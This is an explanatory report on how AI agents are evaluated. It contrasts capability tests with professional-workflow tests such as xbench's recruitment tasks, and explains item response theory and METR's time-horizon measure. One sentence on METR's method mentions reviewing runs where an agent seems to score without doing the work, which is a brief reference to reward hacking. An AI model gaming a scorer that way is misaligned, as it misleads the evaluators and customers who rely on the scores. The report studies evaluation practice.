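# Evaluating AI agents: capability tests, professional-workflow tests and the step to production

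## What an agent evaluation consists of, and the two kinds of test

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or code. An agent evaluation tests how well it does this by giving it a task, letting it run, and scoring what it produces. Developers run evaluations to learn whether a new version improves on the last one, customers use the results to choose between products, and AI companies rely on them when deciding what is safe to release.

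Agents are evaluated with two broad kinds of test. A capability test isolates one ability, such as searching the web, and usually has answers that a grader can check exactly. A professional-workflow test, or workflow test, takes its tasks from a real occupation, such as recruitment, and applies that occupation's standards to the result. The head of a recruitment firm would want to see workflow results, but capability results are more plentiful, so it matters whether they predict workflow results.

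### The parts of an evaluation

Both kinds of test have the same parts, though organisations do not agree on what to call them. In early 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provides a usable set of names.

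*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 hard web-search questions in 13 languages. One German question starts with a video in which a YouTuber shows a new version of a truck-driving game. As he drives through a city, he remarks that the developers put a speed-limit sign on the correct post but should have made the pavement cobblestone. At the real location, a bank stands a few metres back on the left side of the road. The task is to find which of that bank's continuing operations had the second-highest operating profit, according to its remuneration report for 2010. The answer is "Wealth Management & Swiss Bank".

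The task is the question together with its accepted answer. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, so the answer is part of the task even though the agent never sees it. The environment is whatever the agent can look at or change while it works. Here it is the open web, including its videos, maps and company reports, as it stands on the day of the run.

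A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns some of this text into actions, such as a search or a page visit, and feeds the results back. It also supplies the instructions and memory and sets the time limits. In the main set-up of Aji and colleagues, the model alternates between writing and calling tools for up to 25 steps. (Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", the machinery that hands out tasks and records the runs. "Harness" on its own usually means the agent's.)

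An agent is the model and the harness together, so results from a single harness can't show which model is better at searching. Aji and colleagues ran the same questions through different harnesses. With each company's own built-in search, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash got 31.68% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 19.15%. With Exa, a search service that gave both models the same two tools, Gemini fell to 22.22% and GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 26.71%. Neither model had changed, but Gemini went from leading by 12.5 points to trailing by 4.5. In a third harness, built around a team of cooperating agents, Gemini scored 17.73%, partly because 93 of its 423 runs crashed and were counted as wrong.

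An agent's output is what it hands over at the end. For the bank question, the output is a short answer, and only that answer matters. When an agent acts on the world, the grader has to look beyond the output. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight. That statement appears in the transcript, which is the full record of the run, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

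A grader then turns the output into a mark. The grader can be a few lines of code, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades model output. Aji and colleagues used an LLM judge that received the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, and marked the response right or wrong. They let each model mark its own answers, but with answers this short, changing the judge moved the totals by at most 0.80 percentage points.

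The score summarises the marks, in this case as the share of questions answered correctly. Because models behave differently from one run to the next, testers often give an agent several trials at each task. They also need a baseline to compare the score with. On a sample of 30 questions, native speakers who could browse the web but not use a language model got 15 right, and their median attempt took about 55 minutes. Gemini got 13 of the same 30 right, a similar total, but only eight questions were answered correctly by both.

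### The same search, with and without judgement

The question of which division of that bank came second in 2010 is a useful test, even though nobody needs the answer, because it is hard to answer without searching well and trivial to mark. Aji and colleagues required a single short answer so that the difficulty would lie in finding it, not in interpreting it, and they removed 77 candidate questions that models had answered without internet access.

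Isolating an ability is still difficult. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an experiment that removed every search tool from BrowseComp, an older and widely used search test. One model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four tries. Part of a good score on BrowseComp therefore comes from memory.

By comparison, *Introducing xbench*, the launch statement for a set of agent tests run by the venture capital firm HongShan (HSG), describes a start-up that wants to hire a lead AI engineer. The person should have strong open-source experience, know the transformer architecture (the design behind today's language models), and have interned or collaborated at DeepMind or at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. The best candidates may not be on any job board, and the evidence about them is scattered across code repositories, research papers, social media and forums. The agent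 has to search all of these, reconstruct each candidate's background, score the technical fit and draft a first email. HSG estimates that this would typically take a senior headhunter and a technical researcher more than a week.

Much of this is the same searching that the bank question requires: following a clue from one source to the next and putting the pieces together. But the request has no single answer. How much open-source work counts as "strong"? How many names are enough? Two good headhunters could send the client different lists and neither would be wrong. So the grader needs either a headhunter's judgement or some written substitute for it, such as a rubric, a list of separate criteria against which to score the work. Mistakes also weigh differently. A wrong answer about the bank is one lost mark, whereas one invented job history can spoil an otherwise sound shortlist, because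 the client is going to act on it. (HSG offers the request as an illustration; the recruitment tasks that xbench scores are narrower pieces of a headhunter's work, with reference answers.)

Anthropic uses "capability eval" for any test hard enough to leave an agent room to improve, and "regression eval" for a test that guards against losing what the agent could already do. In this report, a capability test is a test of one ability, as opposed to a piece of professional work. A headhunting test is therefore a professional-workflow test here, but it could also be a capability eval in Anthropic's sense.

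### Where xbench draws the line

HSG came to this distinction after models mastered its test questions. The firm began testing models every month for its own use after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and started writing a private question set in March 2023. HSG reports that mainstream models' scores rose from 20–30% to 90–100% within 18 months. In October 2024 it replaced the questions that models had mastered with harder ones, which stayed useful for about six months. Testers call a test saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

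In March 2025, before writing a third set of questions, HSG asked whether ever-harder questions had much to do with economic value. Its doubts were reasonable. AI has quickly become good at coding, which is valuable, while moving bricks on a building site remains nearly impossible for it, and neither fact has anything to do with academic questions. HSG also objected that each new question set broke the comparison with earlier models.

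HSG's *Real-World Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes two tracks, "AGI Tracking" and "Profession-Aligned". The professional track treats the agent as a "digital employee", regardless of which model it uses or how it gets its results. The accompanying paper, *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), lists 18 universities and no company as affiliations, although one of its two contact addresses is at HongShan (HSG). HSG describes itself as an independent third party, but it is also an investor. The paper recommends choosing professions by market size and by whether the technology is half-ready, since mature fields are crowded and immature ones have nothing to sell. Those criteria are reasonable for finding companies, but less obviously right for deciding which kinds of work to test.

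Chen and colleagues contrast the two kinds of test on four points, the first of which is what each test targets. Capability testers look for things that current models do badly, while workflow testers look for work where success would be worth money. The German bank question is a good example of a capability test. Reviewers could send a question back to be made harder, and the questions got harder as the team learned where the leading models were weak, whereas a recruiter's workload does not change because of what models do badly.

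The two kinds of test also differ in their mix of tasks. Capability testers want variety. Aji and colleagues cover a dozen subject areas, though they concede that their questions do not always resemble everyday searches. A workflow test should reflect the mix of tasks in the job. xbench draws on interviews with professionals about how they divide their week and takes its tasks from live business, so that a daily task can count for more than a rare one.

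Chen and colleagues say that existing tests often use a static or simulated environment so that results are repeatable, while a workflow test should run against the real, changing tools and websites that the professional uses. Of the four contrasts, this one is the least reliable description of current practice. HyperBrowseComp is a capability test that runs on the live web. The questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depend on facts that were at most 90 days old when the questions were written, so that models could not already know the answers.

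Finally, the two kinds of test differ in what the score is tied to. In a capability test it is tied to correctness, and tasks that nobody can mark reliably tend to be dropped. In a workflow test, Chen and colleagues want it tied to business indicators, with an LLM judge and a professional rubric where no objective mark exists. The paper's recruitment scores fall short of that aim. HSG mentions conversion rates and closing rates, but the scores depend on how well an agent's answer matches what headhunters wrote down in advance, and nobody checked whether a client hired anyone.

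### A range, with software repair in the middle

The two kinds of test are better thought of as ends of a range, since a test can resemble one kind in its tasks and the other in its grading. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from professional work but grades them as a capability test does. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects, each based on a real issue raised on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent has to write a fix. The grader then runs the project's automated tests, and the fix passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do.

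Automated tests can pass code that a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts, would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written fixes without knowing where they came from. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to solve the problem. That estimate corrects for the maintainers' own inconsistency, since they approved only 68% of human-written fixes that the projects had in fact accepted. METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, unlike human developers, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025.

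Tasks borrowed from real work can also make unreliable tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned of growing contamination, meaning that test questions or answers had got into models' training data, and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation within months. The audit in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. Some of the tests require details that the instructions never mention, and others accept incomplete fixes. OpenAI attributes these faults to the origin of the tasks. People wrote the issues and fixes for one another, often over a long exchange, and without that exchange the instructions may not fully specify the job. The best score on the test had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If the 30% estimate is right, the leading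 model passed a fair number of broken tasks.

Even the most realistic tests differ from the job itself. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests of non-coding digital work: the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these tests to be accompanied by real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not show that an agent could take over an entire profession.

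Three questions remain. Does a good capability score predict good professional work, and how closely? Should agents have to pass some capability threshold before anyone builds, runs or trusts a workflow test? HSG leans towards yes, since it moves an ability on to professional testing once agents have passed the capability threshold. And what must an employer or developer still measure after the agent has started live work, with real users and real consequences for mistakes?

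## How capability tests isolate an ability and put it on a scale

Whether a capability score predicts professional work depends partly on how testers produced it. They have to choose an ability and write questions that require it and little else. They also need a scale for comparing results from year to year, because questions become less useful over time and agents change.

### Choosing an ability and writing the questions

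HSG sorts an agent's abilities into four tiers: fundamental intelligence, professional proficiency, creative ability and organisational ability. It warns that agents do not always acquire these abilities in order. An agent might organise complicated work impressively and still be unreliable at basic tasks. Because a pass on the top tier does not guarantee a pass on the tiers below it, HSG tracks several abilities in parallel.

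The first public release of xbench has two capability tests. xbench-ScienceQA tests knowledge, and xbench-DeepSearch tests tool use, specifically web search. Neither targets the abilities that HSG considers furthest from solved, such as long-term memory, strategic decision-making, collaboration between agents, and discovering problems rather than solving them. This is understandable, since questions with one right answer are much easier to write about chemistry than about discovering problems.

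Doctoral students from leading universities and experienced people from industry write the ScienceQA questions, which are at graduate level and cover several disciplines. Each question should have a clear answer that a quick search will not find. HSG then tests the question on language models to see how difficult it is, tries it in a search engine, and has other people review it.

Each check catches a different fault. A question that every model gets right can't separate a good model from a poor one, and a question that a search engine can answer tests lookup instead of reasoning. Reviewers catch faults that neither of these trials would reveal, such as a question with two defensible answers or a mistake in the reference answer. A mistaken reference answer is especially unfair to strong models, because their correct answers are marked wrong.

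But if testers discard questions that today's models can already answer, those models will score lower on the remaining questions than they would on the subject as a whole. A model that scores 30% on such a test of graduate-level science has correctly answered 30% of a set of questions chosen partly because models failed them, so the score does not measure how much of the subject the model has mastered.

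DeepSearch is meant to test a longer chain of work, in which the agent has to plan its search, gather information, reason about what it finds and put the result together. HSG criticizes older tests for covering only part of this chain. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, tests whether a model can retrieve a fact but requires no planning. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, tests reasoning but reveals less about searching.

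People write the DeepSearch questions by hand and check one another's work to make sure that each question is new, that its answer is correct and that no other answer fits. It is hard to confirm that no other answer fits. In the earlier question about a bank's operating profit, a writer who starts from one bank and adds clues knows that this bank fits them, but would have to check every other bank in the world to be sure that none of those do. If a second person searches independently and finds the same answer, that is good evidence that it is the only one, but not proof.

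HSG also wrote the questions for the Chinese-language internet, which it says reduces dependence on any single source. An agent whose search tool covers Chinese websites badly will therefore score badly, however well it plans. Each question requires planning, searching, reasoning and summarising, so a wrong answer doesn't show which of them went wrong. DeepSearch isolates searching from the rest of a recruiter's job, such as negotiating a salary or winning a candidate's trust, but it doesn't isolate the parts of searching from one another.

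### How questions wear out

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two recent examples of saturated tests. It reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The next model can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point on ARC-AGI-3, no matter how much better it is. The score still shows what GPT-6 Astra can do, but the test can no longer show whether another model can do more.

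Contamination is worse in one respect, because it makes the score misleading. HSG observes that once a set of questions is fixed, models eventually learn it. People discuss the questions and share copies online, and developers train the next model on those pages. Agents that can browse may also find a page with the answer during the test. HSG released DeepSearch openly, so other people can inspect the questions and rerun the test, but this also makes leakage more likely.

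Contamination and real progress both raise test scores. One way to tell them apart is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model should do about as well on the new questions as before if it has the ability, and worse if it has memorised the old answers. However, nobody can guarantee in advance that the new questions will be as difficult as the old ones.

HSG refreshes the questions for both tests every quarter and publishes results every month. Agents tested in the same quarter face the same questions, so their scores can be compared fairly. If an agent scores 60% at the end of one quarter and its successor scores 55% at the start of the next, readers cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the successor is worse or the new questions are harder.

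Chen and colleagues explain why an older remedy, running the previous agent on the new questions, often fails with agents. Companies constantly update their products and take old versions offline, so the previous agent may no longer exist. The web changes too, and a question that was hard in June may be easy in October because somebody has published a helpful page. The results of a live test therefore form a table with a row for each round of testing, a column for each version of each product, and many cells that nobody can ever fill. Each row gives a good ranking of the agents tested in that round, but the table as it stands doesn't show how much one company's agent has progressed between rounds.

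### Item response theory

To deal with the holes, HSG uses item response theory, or IRT, a family of statistical models that is best known from educational testing. IRT estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from whatever results exist. Chen and colleagues use this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that an agent answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the agent's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker agents from stronger ones. For a given question, p depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the agent has an even chance of answering correctly. That chance rises with the agent's ability.

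For example, three agents with abilities of 1, 0 and −1 might attempt a question of difficulty 0 on the same scale.

| Agent's ability (θ) | Chance of success if a = 1 | Chance of success if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The strongest agent's chance of answering correctly is 46 percentage points above the weakest agent's when a = 1, and 76 points above it when a = 2. Doubling the discrimination makes the curve steeper, so a single answer, correct or incorrect, is much better evidence of which agent gave it.

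In Chen and colleagues' formula, a higher discrimination (a) gives a question a steeper slope and a narrower useful range. With a = 2, agents at ability 2 and ability 3 have chances of about 98% and 99.8% of answering correctly, so the question hardly distinguishes them. With a = 1, the chances are 88% and 95%. Chen and colleagues write the opposite, that questions with higher discrimination typically have "a gentler slope" and can therefore differentiate a wider range of abilities, and HSG's explanation repeats the mistake. If the software follows the formula, the mistake doesn't affect the estimated abilities, but anyone who chose questions by following the explanation would pick the wrong ones.

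IRT makes it possible to compare scores from tests of different difficulty. Suppose that every question has a = 1 and that the spring questions all have difficulty 0. Agent X gets 73% of them right, which puts its ability at 1. In the autumn, X gets only 50% on a new set of questions. If X has not changed, the new questions must have a difficulty of 1. Agent Y, which did not exist in the spring, gets 73% on the autumn test. This matches X's spring score, but Y's ability is 2 because its questions were harder.

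This comparison depends on X, the only thing the two rounds have in common. Without X, we couldn't tell whether Y was stronger and its questions harder, or Y was weaker and its questions easier. Keeping some old questions would also link the rounds, but it would leave those questions exposed for longer. X's ability also has to stay the same between rounds. If the company behind X had quietly improved it over the summer, the model's estimates of the autumn questions' difficulty and of Y's ability would both be too low. The assumption that X hasn't changed is especially unlikely to hold for agents on the live web, because both the products and the websites keep changing.

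IRT does not fix a saturated test either. Suppose a test has 100 questions, all equally difficult and with a = 1. An agent that goes from 50 right answers to 51 gains 0.04 units of estimated ability, while one that goes from 98 to 99 gains 0.70. At 100, the formula gives no finite estimate. So at the top of the scale, a lucky guess or a faulty question can look like a large gain in ability.

The formula gives each agent a single θ, whereas HSG tracks several abilities in parallel because an agent can be advanced in one and behind in another. A single number is a reasonable summary when the questions all draw on much the same skill, as the DeepSearch questions may, but it would be a poor summary for a mixture of all four tiers.

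Chen and colleagues tested the method on results from OpenCompass, a Chinese leaderboard for language models that started in February 2024 and changes its questions every one to three months. The raw scores rank the models within each round but are not comparable between rounds. The IRT estimates, by contrast, rise over time and show Google's Gemini models improving quickly after October 2024. They also show two jumps for the Chinese company DeepSeek, coinciding with the releases of its V2 and R1 models.

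That is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding check. People already believed that models had improved during 2024, so a method with a built-in upward drift would have produced an equally plausible picture. A more convincing check would be to hide some of the results and see whether the estimated abilities predict them. OpenCompass is also an easier case than xbench's professional tests, because its models answer set questions and don't depend on websites that change between rounds.

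### One index from many tests

IRT can also join whole tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale for comparing models over time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes it as another application of item response theory. As with agents X and Y, results from models that have taken several benchmarks show how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, which makes it possible to place a model that has taken only some of them. A new, harder benchmark can take over when an old one saturates, provided enough models have results on both.

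*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a recent change to the calculation, which now produces a range of plausible values for each AI model, with a probability for each value, instead of a single best estimate. According to Barry, this gives the index's margins of uncertainty a sounder basis and allows direct comparisons between models. Readers can then estimate how likely it is that one model is ahead of another, which matters when the leading models have similar scores.

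The overall index scores in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* are close: 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores by subject. In mathematics GPT-6 Astra scores 170, a record, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone who used the overall index to choose between these two models for programming would pick the weaker one, at least as far as these benchmarks can show.

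The index has no natural unit. In IRT, adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, leaves the predictions unchanged. A score of 166 or a two-point lead therefore has meaning only in relation to other models' scores. Nguyen and Fithian present this as a trade-off for being able to combine so many tests. An employer can learn from the index that one model is probably more capable than another, but not whether the difference is worth paying for.

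### Human working time as the unit

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's ability in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where a task's length is the time people typically need for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on tasks in those fields. They generally get the same instructions and resources as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are typically about four attempts at each task. METR calculates the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than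 an ordinary average does. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's page on the method, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a small practice set that METR uses to choose a suitable harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. Each agent then attempts every task in the main set six times. Software scores the results, and people review any run in which the agent seems to have found a way to score without doing the work.

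This produces, for each agent, a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. METR fits a curve to it. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero too. Suppose that the best fit for some agent has α = 5.6 and β = 0.7, with t in minutes. The right-hand side is zero when log₂(t) is 8, so the 50% horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For an 80% chance of success the left-hand side has to be about 1.39, and the horizon shrinks to 65 minutes. A customer who needs an agent to be right four times out of five would be badly misled by the headline figure.

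This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty b, β as the discrimination a, and the logarithm of the agent's 50% horizon as its ability θ. An ordinary IRT model estimates a question's difficulty from how often agents fail it, while METR gets the difficulty by timing people. As long as the human times are right, METR can add new tasks without having to link them to old ones through an agent that took both.

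A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and succeeded some of the time on the rest. For longer tasks, METR wants work whose parts depend on each other, such as repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals the next fault. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

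The two hours are also how long the work takes someone new to the project, because METR times people who start each task with little context, as a new recruit or freelancer would. Somebody who already knew the project would usually be quicker, so METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert needs.

### How much weight the time horizon will bear

The method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that going from three minutes to half an hour adds as much difficulty as going from half an hour to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models, by letting the relationship between time and difficulty bend where the data required it. The relationship was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes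 to half an hour therefore adds little difficulty for the AI models, and much less than going from half an hour to five hours.

Their check was also more demanding than the one on OpenCompass. They repeatedly fitted their models to part of the data and measured how well the models predicted the rest, and the curve that could bend predicted it better. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding affects how to interpret a given stretch of that growth, especially for models whose horizons were in the flat region.

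The human times are uncertain, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much this affects the horizons. METR averages only the successful attempts, and people who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. This error runs in the opposite direction to the one METR points out, and there is no particular reason to expect the two to cancel. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

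The growth rate is much more robust. The doubling time, the time it takes for horizons to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the doubling time stays the same. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the long tasks look shorter than they are relative to the short ones, which could distort the trend.

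The choice of tasks also affects the result. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, though neither model had changed. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR also moved to new testing software at the same time, but attributes only a small share of the difference to that. So refreshing the questions can still shift scores on a scale of human time. METR dealt with this by rerunning old models, but it reran only 14 of 33, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

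By then the test was running out of difficult tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

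### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded with longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured in 2025.

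The trend is steep, but the unit has become less reliable as the tasks have become longer. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time. To time four people on one 40-hour task, METR would have to pay for 160 hours of skilled work, and some of the four might fail. The time horizon was attractive because it replaced an arbitrary scale with something METR had measured, but for the longest tasks, which now determine where the best models fall on the scale, it depends largely on someone's judgment of how long the work would take.

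The update also includes tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

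METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can reach the bar without being one that METR would use. There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for the improvement, and Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

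One likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when software can check the result, as it can in coding and mathematics. Capability tests are also easiest to build for tasks like these, so they are likely to concentrate on the abilities that improve fastest. That would be a reason to interpret scores with caution even if every question were new and no answer had leaked.

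It may also help explain the observation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) that companies' internal data show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's trend would suggest. For a recruiter, the METR result without a number may be the more relevant one. Deciding whether an evaluation is worth using takes professional judgement, as it does with a shortlist of candidates.

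## Turning a job into test tasks

A recruiter reads job descriptions, searches for candidates, phones and interviews them, and negotiates their salaries. To test an agent on this job, someone has to break it into tasks, each with a starting point, a finished product and a way to score it. Some parts of the job cannot be turned into such tasks, so how much a recruitment firm can learn from a score depends on which parts remain.

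### From a recruiter's week to 50 tasks

To build xbench's recruitment test, Chen and colleagues first interviewed headhunters about how they divide their working week and how important each kind of work is. They then listed the types of work and assessed whether AI could do each one with current technology and whether a tester could score the result. The table gives their assessments from 2025.

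| Part of the job | Type of work | Can AI do it? | Can a tester score it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the vacancy | Breaking down the job description | Yes | Yes |
| Analysing the vacancy | Working out which employers have suitable people | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting information | Searching public sources for candidates | Yes | Yes |
| Collecting information | Mapping relationships between people | Yes | Yes |
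| Collecting information | Working out a company's internal structure | No | Yes |
| Completing candidates' details | Filling in a career history | Yes | Yes |
| Completing candidates' details | Gathering information through cold calls | Yes | No |
| Assessing candidates | Screening CVs | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing candidates | Interviewing | No | No |
| Assessing candidates | Giving career guidance | Yes | No |

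Six of the ten types meet both criteria. Cold calls and career guidance fail because there is no clear standard for scoring them, company structure fails because AI could not work it out, and interviewing fails for both reasons. The team then wrote tasks for three of the six.

In "company mapping", the agent reads a job description and names the companies, teams or universities where a headhunter should look for candidates. One vacancy is for an influencer-marketing specialist at a company with an AI product for fans of animation, comics and games. The headhunter's answer includes social media platforms' marketing divisions and agencies that manage online creators.

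In "people-to-info", the agent receives a name and part of a career history and has to find the rest. The task writer splits a candidate's public record, gives one part to the agent and turns the other into questions. For a software developer, one question is what he achieved technically at his current employer.

In an "info-to-people" task, the agent instead starts with a list of conditions and must find the people who meet them. One client wants a general manager who has run a company in a particular industry in mainland China. That company must do its own research and development there rather than just distribute foreign products. Two people fit, but the agent does not know in advance how many to find.

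Chen and colleagues collected these 50 cases from headhunters' work, but the writer of an info-to-people task starts with the right person or group and adds conditions until the answer matches. A real client starts with a vacancy and may find that nobody suitable exists or that the requirements have to change.

Of the 50 tasks, 22 are company mapping, 15 are info-to-people and 13 are people-to-info. Six take a person up to five minutes, eight take five to 20 minutes, 17 take 20 to 40 minutes, and 19 take longer. Most are therefore much smaller than HSG's example of the search for a lead AI engineer.

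### Does this test recruiting?

The test covers part of recruiting. Collecting information typically takes more than half of a recruiter's time and effort, according to Chen and colleagues. Much of the rest is communication: agreeing on requirements with the client, discussing career plans with candidates, negotiating salaries and learning things that people will only say in private. Salary negotiation has no row in the table. The team has left communication out for now because an agent would have to deal with people outside the test, and there is no automatic way to run and score such conversations.

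A high score would be good evidence that an agent can do a recruiter's desk research, but not that it can persuade a contented engineer to return a phone call. The untested work requires different skills, including communication, which Chen and colleagues describe as critical for senior recruiters. The test is therefore more useful to a firm that wants to reduce its junior researchers' workload than to one that wants to replace a senior headhunter.

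The test does not even cover all of a headhunter's desk research. The team checked that public information is enough to solve every task, so the test leaves out a firm's private candidate database and what a headhunter remembers from past conversations. This rule is sensible for a fair and lawful test, but it excludes one of the advantages that clients pay headhunters for.

Professional-workflow tests, like capability tests, leave out work that is hard to score. Chen and colleagues suggest that simulation could make some of this work testable. For instance, a language model could play the candidate in a salary negotiation, and the tester could record the agreed salary. But a simulated candidate has no mortgage or current employer, and an agent might learn to persuade the simulation without getting better at persuading people.

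The team used the feasibility question to leave out tasks that AI could not do in 2025. Every agent would have failed these tasks, but leaving them out means the test can't show when agents become able to do them. One such task, working out a company's internal structure, would have been worth keeping because the team thought a tester could score it.

### Fifty marketing briefs

xbench's second professional test is about influencer marketing, in which companies pay online creators to promote their products. Chen and colleagues list twelve types of work here, and again six pass on both counts. Negotiating the price and the advertising plan fails both, while writing the advertisement and producing the video fail only on scoring. The test covers one type, finding suitable influencers.

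The 50 briefs come from marketing firms' records, with the names of clients and products removed. In one, a client launching a two-basket air fryer has $50,000 to spend in North America and wants 15 influencers on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram who can reach groups such as busy families and people on low-oil diets. Thirty-four briefs are for apps, eight for games and eight for online shopping. A person needs up to half an hour for 18 of the briefs, between half an hour and an hour for ten, one to two hours for 11 and more than two hours for the other 11.

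Chen and colleagues also collected profiles of 836 influencers who had been candidates for such campaigns. The agent searches the platforms themselves rather than picking from this list. To describe what each client was looking for, the tester uses the profiles of the influencers that client chose.

This set is better than the recruitment tasks in one respect. The records show which influencers the marketing firm recommended and which the client then selected, usually between two and 30 for each brief, so the reference answer includes a paying customer's decision. The reference answer in company mapping contains a headhunter's opinion instead. The client's selection still doesn't show whether the campaign led to any sales.

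### Three other ways to find tasks

xbench has 100 professional tasks from two fields. Three larger tests show what happens when testers get their material in other ways.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced professionals write the tasks. They began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total wages among those whose work was at least 60% digital, for a total of 44. To measure how digital an occupation was, they took its list of duties from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had a language model classify each duty as digital or not. They gave more weight to important and frequent duties.

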